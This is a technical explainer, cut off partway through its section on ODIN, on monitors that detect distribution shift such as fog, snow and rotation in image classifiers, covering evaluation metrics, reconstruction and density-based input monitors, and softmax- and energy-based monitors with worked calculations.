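# Detecting distribution shift in image classifiers: monitors that read the image and monitors that read the classifier

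## Covariate shift, monitors and how they are scored

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 50". Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of labelled training images. A classifier can be very accurate on new images that resemble its training images and much worse on images that don't. For example, one trained on daytime photographs may fail at night. This mismatch between the training data and the data the classifier receives in use is called a *distribution shift*.

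A *monitor* is a program that runs alongside the classifier and raises an alarm when conditions seem to have changed, so that a car, for example, can brake or hand control to a person. It can look for the change in the image itself or in the numbers the classifier computes while processing the image. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, suggested that looking at the image works better for changes in pixel values. Judging that claim requires some definitions, a few of which are less settled than they look.

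### What covariate shift is

For an image x with correct label y, p(x) describes how often each image turns up, and p(y|x) gives the probability of each label given the image. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines *covariate shift* as a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays fixed. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. The cartoons look very different from the photographs, but the correct label for a cartoon of a cat is still "cat".

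*Semantic shift* occurs when the classifier receives images of classes it never trained on. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as separate axes. For a system with no "bicycle" label, a bicycle is a semantic shift, nightfall is a covariate shift, and a bicycle at night is both. New classes also change p(x), so detecting a change in p(x) isn't enough to tell which kind of shift has occurred. The difference matters because a classifier can still label a foggy stop sign correctly, but any label it gives the bicycle will be wrong.

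The distinction between covariate and semantic shift also affects scoring. Some researchers count an alarm on a foggy stop sign as a mistake. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), for example, criticises semantic-shift detectors for flagging altered images of familiar classes. For someone who wants to detect covariate shift, such an alarm is a success. Not everyone uses the same terms, however. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2025), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues use "novelty" for new classes and keep "semantic shift" for familiar classes with odd attributes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes or an overturned truck.

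Covariate shifts vary in size. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) separates a change of style, such as photograph to sketch, from a change in sensing conditions, such as different lighting or a degraded camera. It also defines covariate shift in terms of spatial frequency, as a change in the fine detail (high frequencies) that accompanies a given coarse layout (low frequencies), while the distribution of coarse layouts stays the same. This definition suits sensor noise but not fog or darkness, which both alter the coarse layout, so the definition based on p(y|x) is safer to use.

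### Fog, sixes and arrows

Light fog over a stop sign is a simple case of covariate shift. The fog changes the pixels, but a driver still reads "stop", so p(x) changes and p(y|x) doesn't. However, if the training set contains no foggy images, it gives no value of p(y|x) for them, so we can't compare p(y|x) before and after the shift. Calling p(y|x) unchanged therefore assumes that whoever labelled the clear images would give the foggy ones the same labels.

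If the fog is thick enough, the picture becomes a grey rectangle. A researcher who made it from a photograph of a stop sign will still label it "stop sign", but nothing in the picture supports that label. Under a strict definition, this can count as covariate shift, because a grey rectangle was always compatible with every class and the fog has only made grey rectangles common. It doesn't count under the everyday definition, which requires each image to keep its correct label, because a grey rectangle has none. In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues put images that have lost their meaning in a separate category, "anomalies". That seems sensible, because a monitor should raise an alarm for a grey rectangle whatever the classifier predicts.

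A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. If the dataset keeps the label 6, an image that would have been labelled 9 in training is now labelled 6, so p(y|x) has changed and the shift isn't covariate. If someone corrects the label to 9, p(y|x) stays the same, but there may be no shift left to detect, because turning over every 6 and 9 in a balanced set produces a set much like the original. No monitor can detect the rotation from an image that looks like a normal 9, whether it reads the image or the classifier.

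Whether rotating an arrow sign is a covariate shift depends on what else the image shows. A round sign with an upward arrow orders drivers to go straight on. If the image is turned 90 degrees clockwise and cropped tightly, the arrow points right. If the class list has a "turn right" sign with a straight arrow, the correct label changes, as it does when a 6 is turned into a 9. If the list has no such class, the crop looks like a sign that the classifier never learned. But if the frame also shows the post and the horizon on their sides, a person can tell that the camera was tipped and that the sign still means "straight on", so the rotation is a covariate shift. A stop sign stays a stop sign at any angle, so the same rotation can be a covariate shift for some classes in a dataset and something else for others.

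Whether a change in weather counts as covariate shift can also depend on the class list. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that "snow" is a label in ImageNet-21K, a very large image collection, but part of the background in most datasets.

### Synthetic corruptions

Most experiments add fog to images in software because photographing the same objects in clear air and in fog is slow. The usual source is *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C. This dataset contains 75 altered versions of each validation image from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The versions cover 15 types of alteration, each at five severities. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes.

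| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Four spare corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are there for tuning, so that nobody has to tune on the test itself.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built these sets to measure how much accuracy a classifier loses, not to test monitors. The corruptions range from barely visible to ruinous, and the same severity level does more damage with some than with others; fog, for instance, tends to hide an object's class more than a change in brightness does. The fog is a random cloud pattern, generated afresh for each image by the diamond-square algorithm. Its density does not depend on distance, whereas real fog hides far things more than near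 ones. ImageNet-C also stores every image as a lightly compressed JPEG, whatever the corruption, and a monitor that reads pixels could in principle react to traces of that extra compression. ImageNet-C has no rotation; small rotations appear only in a companion set, ImageNet-P, which tests whether predictions stay stable from frame to frame. Researchers who report results on "rotated" images have therefore made their own, so the angle and the treatment of labels are worth checking.

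### What a monitor reads

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers called *activations*. The last layer produces one number per class, the *logits*. A function called *softmax* converts these into positive values that add up to 1, which people often treat as the classifier's confidence. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues groups monitors that are separate from the classifier by whether they read its input, its internal representations, or its output.

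An *input monitor* computes its score from the image alone. It might measure noise and lighting, or try to reconstruct the image and measure the error. A *model-internal monitor* computes its score from the classifier's middle-layer activations, logits or softmax values. The survey uses "internal" differently, for classifiers trained to estimate their own uncertainty.

An input monitor is attractive because engineers can build and check it without touching the classifier, and keep it when they replace the classifier. Ferreira and colleagues see this independence as its weakness, since a monitor that never inspects the classifier has trouble predicting where the classifier will fail.

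Some monitors are hard to classify as one type or the other. Many recent input monitors read not raw pixels but a list of features that summarises the image, produced by a separately trained network called an *external encoder*. These still count as input monitors because they don't use the monitored classifier. However, the features are learned activations, much like those inside the classifier, so the practical difference may be small if both networks were trained on the same data, although even then they can learn different features. "Introspection" monitors are also borderline. During use, they read only the image, but they are trained using the classifier's past failures.

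### One image or many

A monitor can check each image as it arrives, or collect a batch and test whether the batch as a whole looks like the training data. Batch monitors usually use a *two-sample test*, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution.

Some shifts can be detected in a batch of images but not in a single image. Suppose the average brightness of clean images is 120 on a scale of 255, with a standard deviation of 40, and a dirty lens lowers the average to 110. One image can't reveal this shift, since many clean images are darker than 110. But the average over 400 independent images has a standard error of only 40/√400 = 2, so a drop of 10 is five standard errors and very unlikely to arise by chance. Testing in batches delays detection, and an alarm applies to the whole batch without identifying which images caused it. Results for batches therefore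 can't be compared directly with results for single images.

### Counting the errors

When a monitor judges single images, its *false alarm rate* is the share of clean images it flags, and its *miss rate* is the share of shifted images it does not flag. Clean images are unshifted images from the same distribution as the training data. Neither rate measures whether the classifier labelled the images correctly.

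The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) combines both errors in one number. Call a flagged shifted image a true positive (TP), a flagged clean image a false positive (FP), an unflagged clean image a true negative (TN) and an unflagged shifted image a false negative (FN). Then

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The MCC runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right). If a monitor flags 20 of 100 clean images and 80 of 100 shifted ones, the numerator is 80 × 80 − 20 × 20 = 6,000, the denominator is √(100 × 100 × 100 × 100) = 10,000, and the MCC is 0.6.

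Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, favour MCC because it is high only when all four counts are good. A monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero, but its MCC is 0 by convention (the formula gives 0/0). However, MCC also depends on the mix of clean and shifted images. If the monitor from the example were tested on 1,000 clean images instead of 100, with the same error rates, its MCC would drop to about 0.40 because it would flag more clean images by mistake. MCC values from test sets with different mixes therefore aren't comparable.

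Most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm only when it exceeds a threshold. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. If three clean images score 1, 2 and 4 and three shifted images score 3, 5 and 6, the shifted image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. A value well below 0.5 means that the score responds to the shift, but in the wrong direction.

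*FPR95* fixes one error rate at 5% and reports the other, but papers differ on which one they fix. If clean images are the "positive" class, the threshold is set to accept 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of shifted images that the monitor also accepts. If shifted images are the positive class, the threshold is set to catch 95% of them, and FPR95 is the false alarm rate on clean images. The two definitions can give quite different values for the same monitor on the same images. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found both in the literature, along with papers that don't state which they use.

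### The threshold

A monitor in use has to decide whether to flag each image as it arrives. Its designers must therefore set the threshold beforehand, using clean images, without knowing whether fog, snow or a cracked lens will come. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection From Semantic Similarity Scores* (2020) suggests a threshold that flags about 5% of held-out clean images. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) instead uses clean images that the classifier gets wrong as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. A 5% false alarm rate is high for some uses. With a camera that takes ten frames a second, it would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average, even when the images have not shifted.

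Fixing the false alarm rate does not determine the miss rate, which depends on the images the monitor receives. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show how widely the miss rate can vary in their tests of ODIN, a monitor that reads softmax outputs, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Their unfamiliar images came from other datasets, so this is mostly semantic shift, but thresholds work the same way under covariate shift.

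| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at 19.6% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (varied objects) | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.979 | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.899 | 50.9% | 17.0% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.90, the monitor misses half of the house numbers when its threshold is set for 5% false alarms. The looser threshold, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tuned on another dataset, cuts the misses to 17% but nearly quadruples the false alarms. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including ones that no one would use. Researchers usually compute it for one shift at a time, so it doesn't test whether a single threshold works for all shifts.

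MCC has the opposite fault, since it measures a monitor's performance at only one threshold. Suppose a monitor gives every shifted image a higher score than every clean one, so its AUROC is 1, but its threshold is so low that it flags all 100 shifted images and 99 of the 100 clean ones. Its MCC is 0.07. A low MCC may mean that the score carries no information about the shift, or only that the threshold is badly chosen, and we can't determine which from the MCC alone.

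## Monitors that read the image

An input monitor can score an image by measuring simple properties, trying to rebuild the image from a compressed version, or estimating how probable it is. These methods respond differently to fog, snow and rotation, and basic arithmetic can explain the differences.

Let x be the brightness of a pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Uniform fog mixes every pixel with the fog's own brightness c:

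$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,c$$

Here a is the thickness of the fog, from 0 (clear air) to 1 (a blank rectangle). If an image's pixels have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, adding fog with a = 0.5 and c = 0.9 raises the mean to 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.675. The standard deviation halves to 0.125, because the term ac shifts every pixel equally and doesn't affect their spread. This fog is simpler than the fog in ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, where c varies across the image in a cloud pattern.

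### Summary statistics

The simplest monitors measure a few properties of the image. Brightness is the mean of the pixel values, and contrast is their standard deviation. A common measure of sharpness is the variance of the *Laplacian*, which is the sum of a pixel's four neighbours minus four times the pixel itself. The Laplacian is zero in a flat area and large at an edge. A colour histogram records what share of the red, green and blue values falls into each of several ranges.

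To build such a monitor, engineers compute the statistic for many clean images and record its average and standard deviation. The monitor then flags any image whose value is too far above or below the average. Suppose the contrast of clean images averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and their brightness averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The foggy image's contrast is then 2.5 standard deviations below average, and its brightness is 1.9 standard deviations above average. With a threshold of two standard deviations, only the contrast monitor flags the image.

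Fog also halves every difference between neighbouring pixels, so the variance of the Laplacian falls to a quarter. The histogram changes even more. A black pixel becomes 0.45 and a white one becomes 0.95, so no pixel in the foggy image is darker than 0.45. One way to compare two histograms is to calculate the share of pixels that would have to change range to turn one into the other. If half of the clean image's pixels were darker than 0.45, that share is at least 50%.

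In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues call simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors because it helps make them reliable. A monitor that uses summary statistics is about as simple as a monitor can be, and an engineer can tell from the alarm what changed. However, someone has to choose the statistics beforehand, and a monitor of mean brightness, for example, will miss blur, which hardly changes that mean. More statistics cover more shifts but cause more false alarms. Four independent statistics, each with a 5% false alarm rate, together flag 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of clean images unless the engineers loosen the thresholds.

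Shifts are also harder to detect when the clean images are varied. If the training set contains tunnels, snowfields and night scenes, for example, almost any brightness is normal, and only extreme changes will stand out.

### Reconstruction

A reconstruction monitor learns to compress clean images and rebuild them. Its score is the reconstruction error, usually the sum of squared pixel differences between the image and the rebuilt copy. Because the monitor learns a compression suited to clean images, it should rebuild other images less accurately.

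*Principal component analysis* (PCA) does this with linear algebra. It treats an image with n pixels as a point in n-dimensional space, computes the average training image μ, and finds the k directions in which the training images vary most. To rebuild an image, it keeps only the part of x − μ that lies along those directions. If the columns of the matrix U are the k directions, then

$$\hat{x} = \mu + UU^{\top}(x-\mu), \qquad \text{error} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

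A training set of two-pixel images might consist of (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.8). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and the images vary in only one direction, with both pixels getting brighter together. PCA with k = 1 rebuilds (0.9, 0.1) as (0.5, 0.5), so the error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. But it rebuilds (1, 1) perfectly, even though (1, 1) is brighter than any training image, because the error doesn't rise when an image moves along the direction in which the training images vary.

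This is a problem with fog. Under the fog equation, the foggy image differs from the average image by

$$x'-\mu = (1-a)(x-\mu) + a(c-\mu)$$

where c now stands for a blank image of the fog's brightness. The first term contains the detail of the original image. With a = 0.5 it is half as large, so the part of the squared error that comes from image detail falls to a quarter. The second term is smooth, because it is the difference between a blank image and an average of many photographs. Photographs vary a lot in overall brightness, so PCA will usually rebuild most of this term. The foggy image can therefore have a *lower* error than the same image in clear air, and a monitor that flags high errors will miss it.

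An *autoencoder* replaces PCA with two neural networks. An encoder compresses the image into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Since the networks aren't linear, the factor of a quarter no longer holds exactly, but a low-contrast image still has less detail to lose. Autoencoders are also hard to tune. *DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) explains that a code that is too short spoils the copies of clean images too, while one that is too long lets the network copy any image, including shifted ones. It adds that copies from variational autoencoders (VAEs), which train the codes to follow a known distribution, typically lack fine detail. A blurred image has little fine detail, so a VAE may rebuild it more easily than a sharp one.

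Viviers and colleagues trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, using a score that combines how well the VAE copies an image with how unusual the image's code is. From the mildest severity to the worst, the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.98 for Gaussian noise, but fell from 0.43 to 0.10 for blur, from 0.32 to 0.04 for fog, and from 0.24 to 0.00 for reduced contrast. On these last three corruptions, the score tended to rate corrupted images as more normal than clean ones, and this error grew as the shift became more obvious to a person.

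The same researchers also tested a reconstruction monitor that did detect fog. It uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then removes it step by step. When they compared each image with its reconstruction using features from a separate network, the AUROC for fog rose from 0.57 to 0.95. But for reduced contrast, it stayed at about 0.50 at every severity. Reduced contrast is the corruption closest to uniform fog, so the monitor may have been detecting the fog's cloud pattern rather than the loss of contrast. If so, it might do less well on real fog that is thick and even.

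### A discriminator in place of the error

Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection*, kept the idea of rebuilding the image but used a second network to produce the score. Their method, often shortened to ALOCC, has a reconstructor R and a discriminator D, both trained only on images of a "target" class. Training goes as follows:

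1. Add random Gaussian noise to a training image X, giving a noisy image X̃.
2. Let R rebuild it, giving R(X̃).
3. Adjust D so that it gives high scores to original images and low scores to rebuilt ones.
4. Adjust R so that D gives its output a higher score, while keeping that output close to X.

The first part of the objective is the usual one for a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other:

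$$\min_R \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(X)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(R(\tilde X)))]$$

R is also trained to minimise the squared reconstruction error, ‖X − R(X̃)‖², weighted by λ = 0.4. Training stops once this error is small enough.

In use, the monitor computes D(R(X)) and flags the image if the result doesn't exceed a threshold. It doesn't directly use the reconstruction error. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), one benefit is that normal images can still pass as normal even when R reconstructs them badly.

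Sabokrou and colleagues tested the method on unfamiliar digits, unfamiliar objects and unusual events in a video of pedestrians. With one familiar category from Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, the AUROC was 0.932 when D scored the original image and 0.942 when it scored the rebuilt one. These are good results for semantic shift, but the experiments did not include fog, snow or rotation.

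R's training on noisy images may also make covariate shift harder to detect, because it teaches R to remove noise. If a failing sensor produces a noisy picture of a familiar object, R may clean it up before D scores it, removing the evidence of the fault. This is useful for detecting new objects regardless of noise, but a covariate-shift monitor should detect the noise. Caetano and colleagues' own monitor, DisCoPatch, also relies on a discriminator, but it scores patches of the image directly.

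The 2021 benchmark used a different version of the method. Ferreira and colleagues, who call it ALOOC, trained a separate model for each class and flagged an image when its reconstruction loss exceeded the average training loss for that class. Their score was therefore a reconstruction error rather than D(R(X)), so the calculation for fog applies to it more directly. The threshold is unusual because half of the training images exceed it if the losses are spread evenly around their average. With one model per class, the monitor also needs a way to choose a model for each new image. If it uses the classifier's predicted label, it is no longer independent of the classifier.

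### Density models

A density model estimates p(x), the probability density of an image, and the simplest monitor based on one flags images with low density. Researchers call p(x) the *likelihood* of the image under the model. A *normalizing flow* is a density model that computes it exactly. It is a reversible network f that turns each image x into a point z = f(x), trained so that the points follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

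$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term measures how probable z is under the Gaussian. The second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. For example, suppose an image has a single pixel and f(x) = (x − 0.45)/0.25. A pixel value of 0.45 becomes z = 0, where the standard Gaussian has density 0.399. Since f stretches distances by a factor of 4, the density at x = 0.45 is 4 × 0.399 ≈ 1.60.

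Computing the determinant for a whole image would normally be very slow. Flows such as Glow avoid this with *coupling layers*. Each layer splits the values into two groups, leaves one unchanged, and uses it to compute how much to scale and shift the other. The layer's determinant is then just the product of the scaling factors.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a model trained on one kind of image does not always give lower likelihoods to other kinds. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

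| Images given to the CIFAR-10 model | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| Images of a single colour | 0.589 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value between the CIFAR-10 test images and the house numbers adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model assigned far higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to images like those it was trained on, and it assigned even higher likelihoods to blank images. The problem also appeared in a VAE and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. Neither averaging five Glow models nor making the stretching term the same for all images helped.

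Nalisnick and colleagues trace the fault to variance. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they sit near the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. To check this, the researchers moved the pixels of both datasets towards mid-grey, which is the fog equation with a grey c, and the likelihoods rose. So the explanation also applies to covariate shift, although house numbers are a semantic shift. The explanation relies on an approximation that is exact only near the average image, but the greying experiment does not.

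A crude density model that treats every pixel as an independent Gaussian with mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.25 shows the size of the effect. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of a pixel is −(x − 0.45)²/0.125. For clean images, the squared distance from 0.45 averages 0.25² = 0.0625. Grey fog, with a = 0.5 and c = 0.45, cuts this to 0.125² ≈ 0.0156. The log-likelihood rises by 0.375 per pixel, so the model rates foggy images as more likely than clean ones. White fog, with c = 0.9, also moves the mean by 0.225, so the squared distance becomes 0.125² + 0.225² ≈ 0.0663. The log-likelihood then falls by only 0.03 per pixel, because the lower contrast almost offsets the shift in mean. Real flows also use the relations between neighbouring pixels, so their numbers will differ.

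### The two-sided test

If shifted images can have likelihoods that are too high, a monitor can flag those as well. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) gave a theoretical reason for doing so in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. In high dimensions, the most probable point differs from the points that usually occur. A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all random samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 from it, because thousands of small deviations add up. The region where samples usually fall is called the *typical set*. By analogy, a blank image would be close to the centre, where the density is high but real photographs never occur.

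Formally, N images belong to the typical set if

$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n) - H\right| \le \epsilon$$

where H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the distribution, and ε is a small tolerance. The test estimates H from clean images and raises an alarm when the difference is too large in either direction. N can be 1, which gives a monitor for single images. Nalisnick and colleagues report that the test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

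Results from Viviers and colleagues show that the test doesn't solve everything. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and compared plain likelihood with a two-sided score. To compute the score, they measure how far the log-likelihood is from its usual value and how far the size of its gradient is from its usual size, put both distances on the same scale, and add them. They call the size of the gradient "typicality", which is not the same as the 2019 test. The table gives the AUROC at the mildest and the worst severity.

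| Corruption of CIFAR-10 | Plain likelihood | Two-sided score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.44 → 0.05 | 0.49 → 0.82 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.39 → 0.02 | 0.50 → 0.91 |
| Fog | 0.45 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.54 |
| Snow | 0.63 → 0.71 | 0.51 → 0.61 |

The two-sided score fixes the worst failures, on blur and contrast, but it is worse than plain likelihood on snow and barely better than chance on fog. This is partly because a two-sided test also penalises clean images that fall on the opposite side of the average from the shifted ones. Suppose the scores of clean and foggy images follow bell curves of equal width, and plain likelihood has an AUROC of 0.22. A monitor designed for fog, which raises the likelihood, could reverse the score and reach 0.78, while a two-sided monitor would reach only 0.78² + 0.22² ≈ 0.66.

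Two simultaneous shifts can also hide each other. In the crude Gaussian model, grey fog reduces the variance of the pixels from 0.0625 to 0.0156. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.22 restores almost exactly the lost variance, so the average likelihood returns to normal even though the image is foggy and noisy. A good flow would probably detect that the noise doesn't follow the shapes in the picture, but the two-sided test itself doesn't guarantee this. One response is to model only part of the image, as Viviers and colleagues do with CovariateFlow, a flow for fine detail. Another is to replace the pixels with features from an external encoder.

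### Snow

Snow adds small, bright marks with sharp edges, so its effect on image statistics is almost the opposite of fog's. Suppose one-pixel white flakes cover 2% of an image with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The mean rises only to 0.461 and the standard deviation to about 0.259, so monitors of brightness and contrast are unlikely to detect the snow.

Sharpness changes much more. On a flat background of 0.45, the Laplacian at a flake is 4 × 0.45 − 4 × 1 = −2.2, and at each of the flake's four neighbours it is 0.55. The squared values add up to 2.2² + 4 × 0.55² = 6.05 per flake. With flakes on 2% of the pixels, this adds about 0.12 to the variance of the Laplacian. If the clean image's variance was 0.01, the flakes make it roughly thirteen times as high.

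A reconstruction monitor's error should also rise, because scattered flakes don't lie along the main directions in which photographs vary. Each flake that the monitor fails to reconstruct adds about 0.55² ≈ 0.30 to the squared error. A density model that has learned that neighbouring pixels are usually similar should also give snowy images a lower likelihood.

Heavy snow also whitens the whole scene and hides detail, as fog does, which may be why more snow doesn't always make detection easier. In tests by Viviers and colleagues, the VAE's AUROC for snow rose from 0.58 to 0.71 at the third severity level, then fell to 0.65 at the fifth. The AUROC for Glow's plain likelihood peaked at 0.75 at the second level.

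### Rotation

Rotating a square image by 90 degrees moves its pixels without changing their values, so the histogram, mean and standard deviation stay the same. The Laplacian weights all four neighbours equally, so its variance doesn't change either. A monitor that thresholds these statistics therefore can't detect the rotation.

PCA, autoencoders and flows can in principle detect a rotated image, because they learn where things usually appear. In street photographs, for example, the sky is usually at the top. This only works if the training images have a usual orientation. Rotation is much harder to detect in a tight crop of a round sign on a plain background, because only the sign's markings change.

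A rotation by 25 degrees creates a different problem. The corners of the turned image stick out of the frame, and parts of the frame are left empty. For a square frame turned by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the share that the turned image still covers is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2}{1+\sin\theta+\cos\theta}$$

At 25 degrees this is 2/(1 + 0.423 + 0.906) ≈ 0.86, so about 14% of the frame is empty. In a 32 × 32 image, that is about 145 pixels, which the software has to fill. If it fills them with black, an image with a mean brightness of 0.45 drops to about 0.39, and the darkest range of its histogram gains 14 percentage points. Even a histogram monitor could then detect the rotation easily.

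A tilted camera would not produce the black corners that software rotation adds, because it would record whatever part of the scene was there. A monitor that has learned to detect the black fill may score well in an experiment but fail to detect a tilted camera on a car. The software also estimates pixel values between the original ones, which slightly blurs the image, so a sharpness monitor may react to this processing too. Rotating the image by 90 degrees causes neither problem.

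Researchers can remove the fill by cropping every image, clean and rotated, to a central square with sides 1/(sin θ + cos θ) times the original, where θ is the rotation angle. At 25 degrees, the crop keeps about 75% of each side, or 24 of 32 pixels. If the AUROC drops sharply after cropping, the monitor was probably relying on the corners.

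## Monitors that read the classifier

An input monitor needs its own model of what clean images look like, whereas a model-internal monitor uses numbers that the classifier already computes to label an image. The shifts a model-internal monitor can detect depend on which of these numbers it uses.

### One image through a classifier

Suppose a classifier has three classes, "stop", "speed limit 50" and "give way", and receives a clear photograph of a stop sign. Its early layers compute activations that respond to edges, colours and textures. Later layers combine these into activations that respond to shapes and whole objects. The last layer before the logits is the *penultimate layer*. In this example it has four neurons, with activations a = (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5), though real networks often have hundreds or thousands.

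The classifier then computes its logits as weighted sums of these activations:

$$f_{\text{stop}} = 2a_1, \qquad f_{50} = a_2, \qquad f_{\text{give way}} = a_3 - a_4$$

This gives logits of (4, 1, 0). Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the value for "stop" is 54.6/58.3 ≈ 0.94. Different monitors use values from different stages of this computation.

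| Stage | Values for the stop sign | Monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Early and middle layers | thousands of activations | SAID; sometimes box and distance monitors |
| Penultimate layer | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | box, Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour; ReAct changes these values |
| Logits | 4, 1, 0 | energy |
| Softmax | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | maximum softmax probability, ODIN |

### Softmax and energy

The simplest output monitor flags an image when the classifier's highest softmax value for it falls below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this value, the *maximum softmax probability*, as a baseline for other methods.

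Suppose a loss of contrast halves all four penultimate activations. The logits become (2, 0.5, 0), and the highest softmax value falls from 0.94 to 0.74, so a monitor that flags values below 0.8 would detect the shift. In a real network, halving the contrast of an image rarely halves the activations exactly, because the layers also add constants and often rescale their inputs.

The softmax value is a poor measure of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the highest softmax value averaged 91%. They explain that softmax uses exponentials, so small differences between logits become large differences between softmax values. The monitor can still be useful, because it only needs clean images to score higher than shifted ones. If nearly all clean digits score above 99%, a score of 91% is suspicious.

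Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the softmax value with an *energy score*:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

T is a constant called the temperature, here set to 1. Clean images should have low energy, so the monitor raises an alarm when −E is too small. For the clear stop sign, −E is log 58.3 ≈ 4.07. When the logits shrink by half, −E falls to 2.31.

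With T = 1, the logarithm of the highest softmax value equals the highest logit plus E. For the stop sign, this is 4 − 4.07 = −0.07, the logarithm of 0.94. The highest softmax value therefore depends only on the gaps between the logits, while the energy also depends on their overall level. If a shift lowers every logit by 1, to (3, 0, −1), the highest softmax value stays at 0.94, but −E falls to 3.07. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier produced a softmax value of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 for an image of a house number, while −E was 11.19 for the first and 7.11 for the second.

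An energy monitor can also miss shifts that a softmax monitor detects. If fog makes the sign equally likely to be "stop" or "speed limit 50", with logits of (3.36, 3.36, 0), −E is still 4.07, but the highest softmax value drops to 0.49.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is the better score because it is aligned with the probability density of the images. They reason that training lowers the energy of the training images. But adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy without changing its softmax values, and the usual training loss depends only on the softmax values. The loss therefore doesn't determine the energy, and we need experiments to find out whether shifted images have higher energy than clean ones.

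### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made two changes to the softmax monitor. Their method, ODIN, divides the logits by a temperature before applying softmax, and it slightly alters the image before scoring it:

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$

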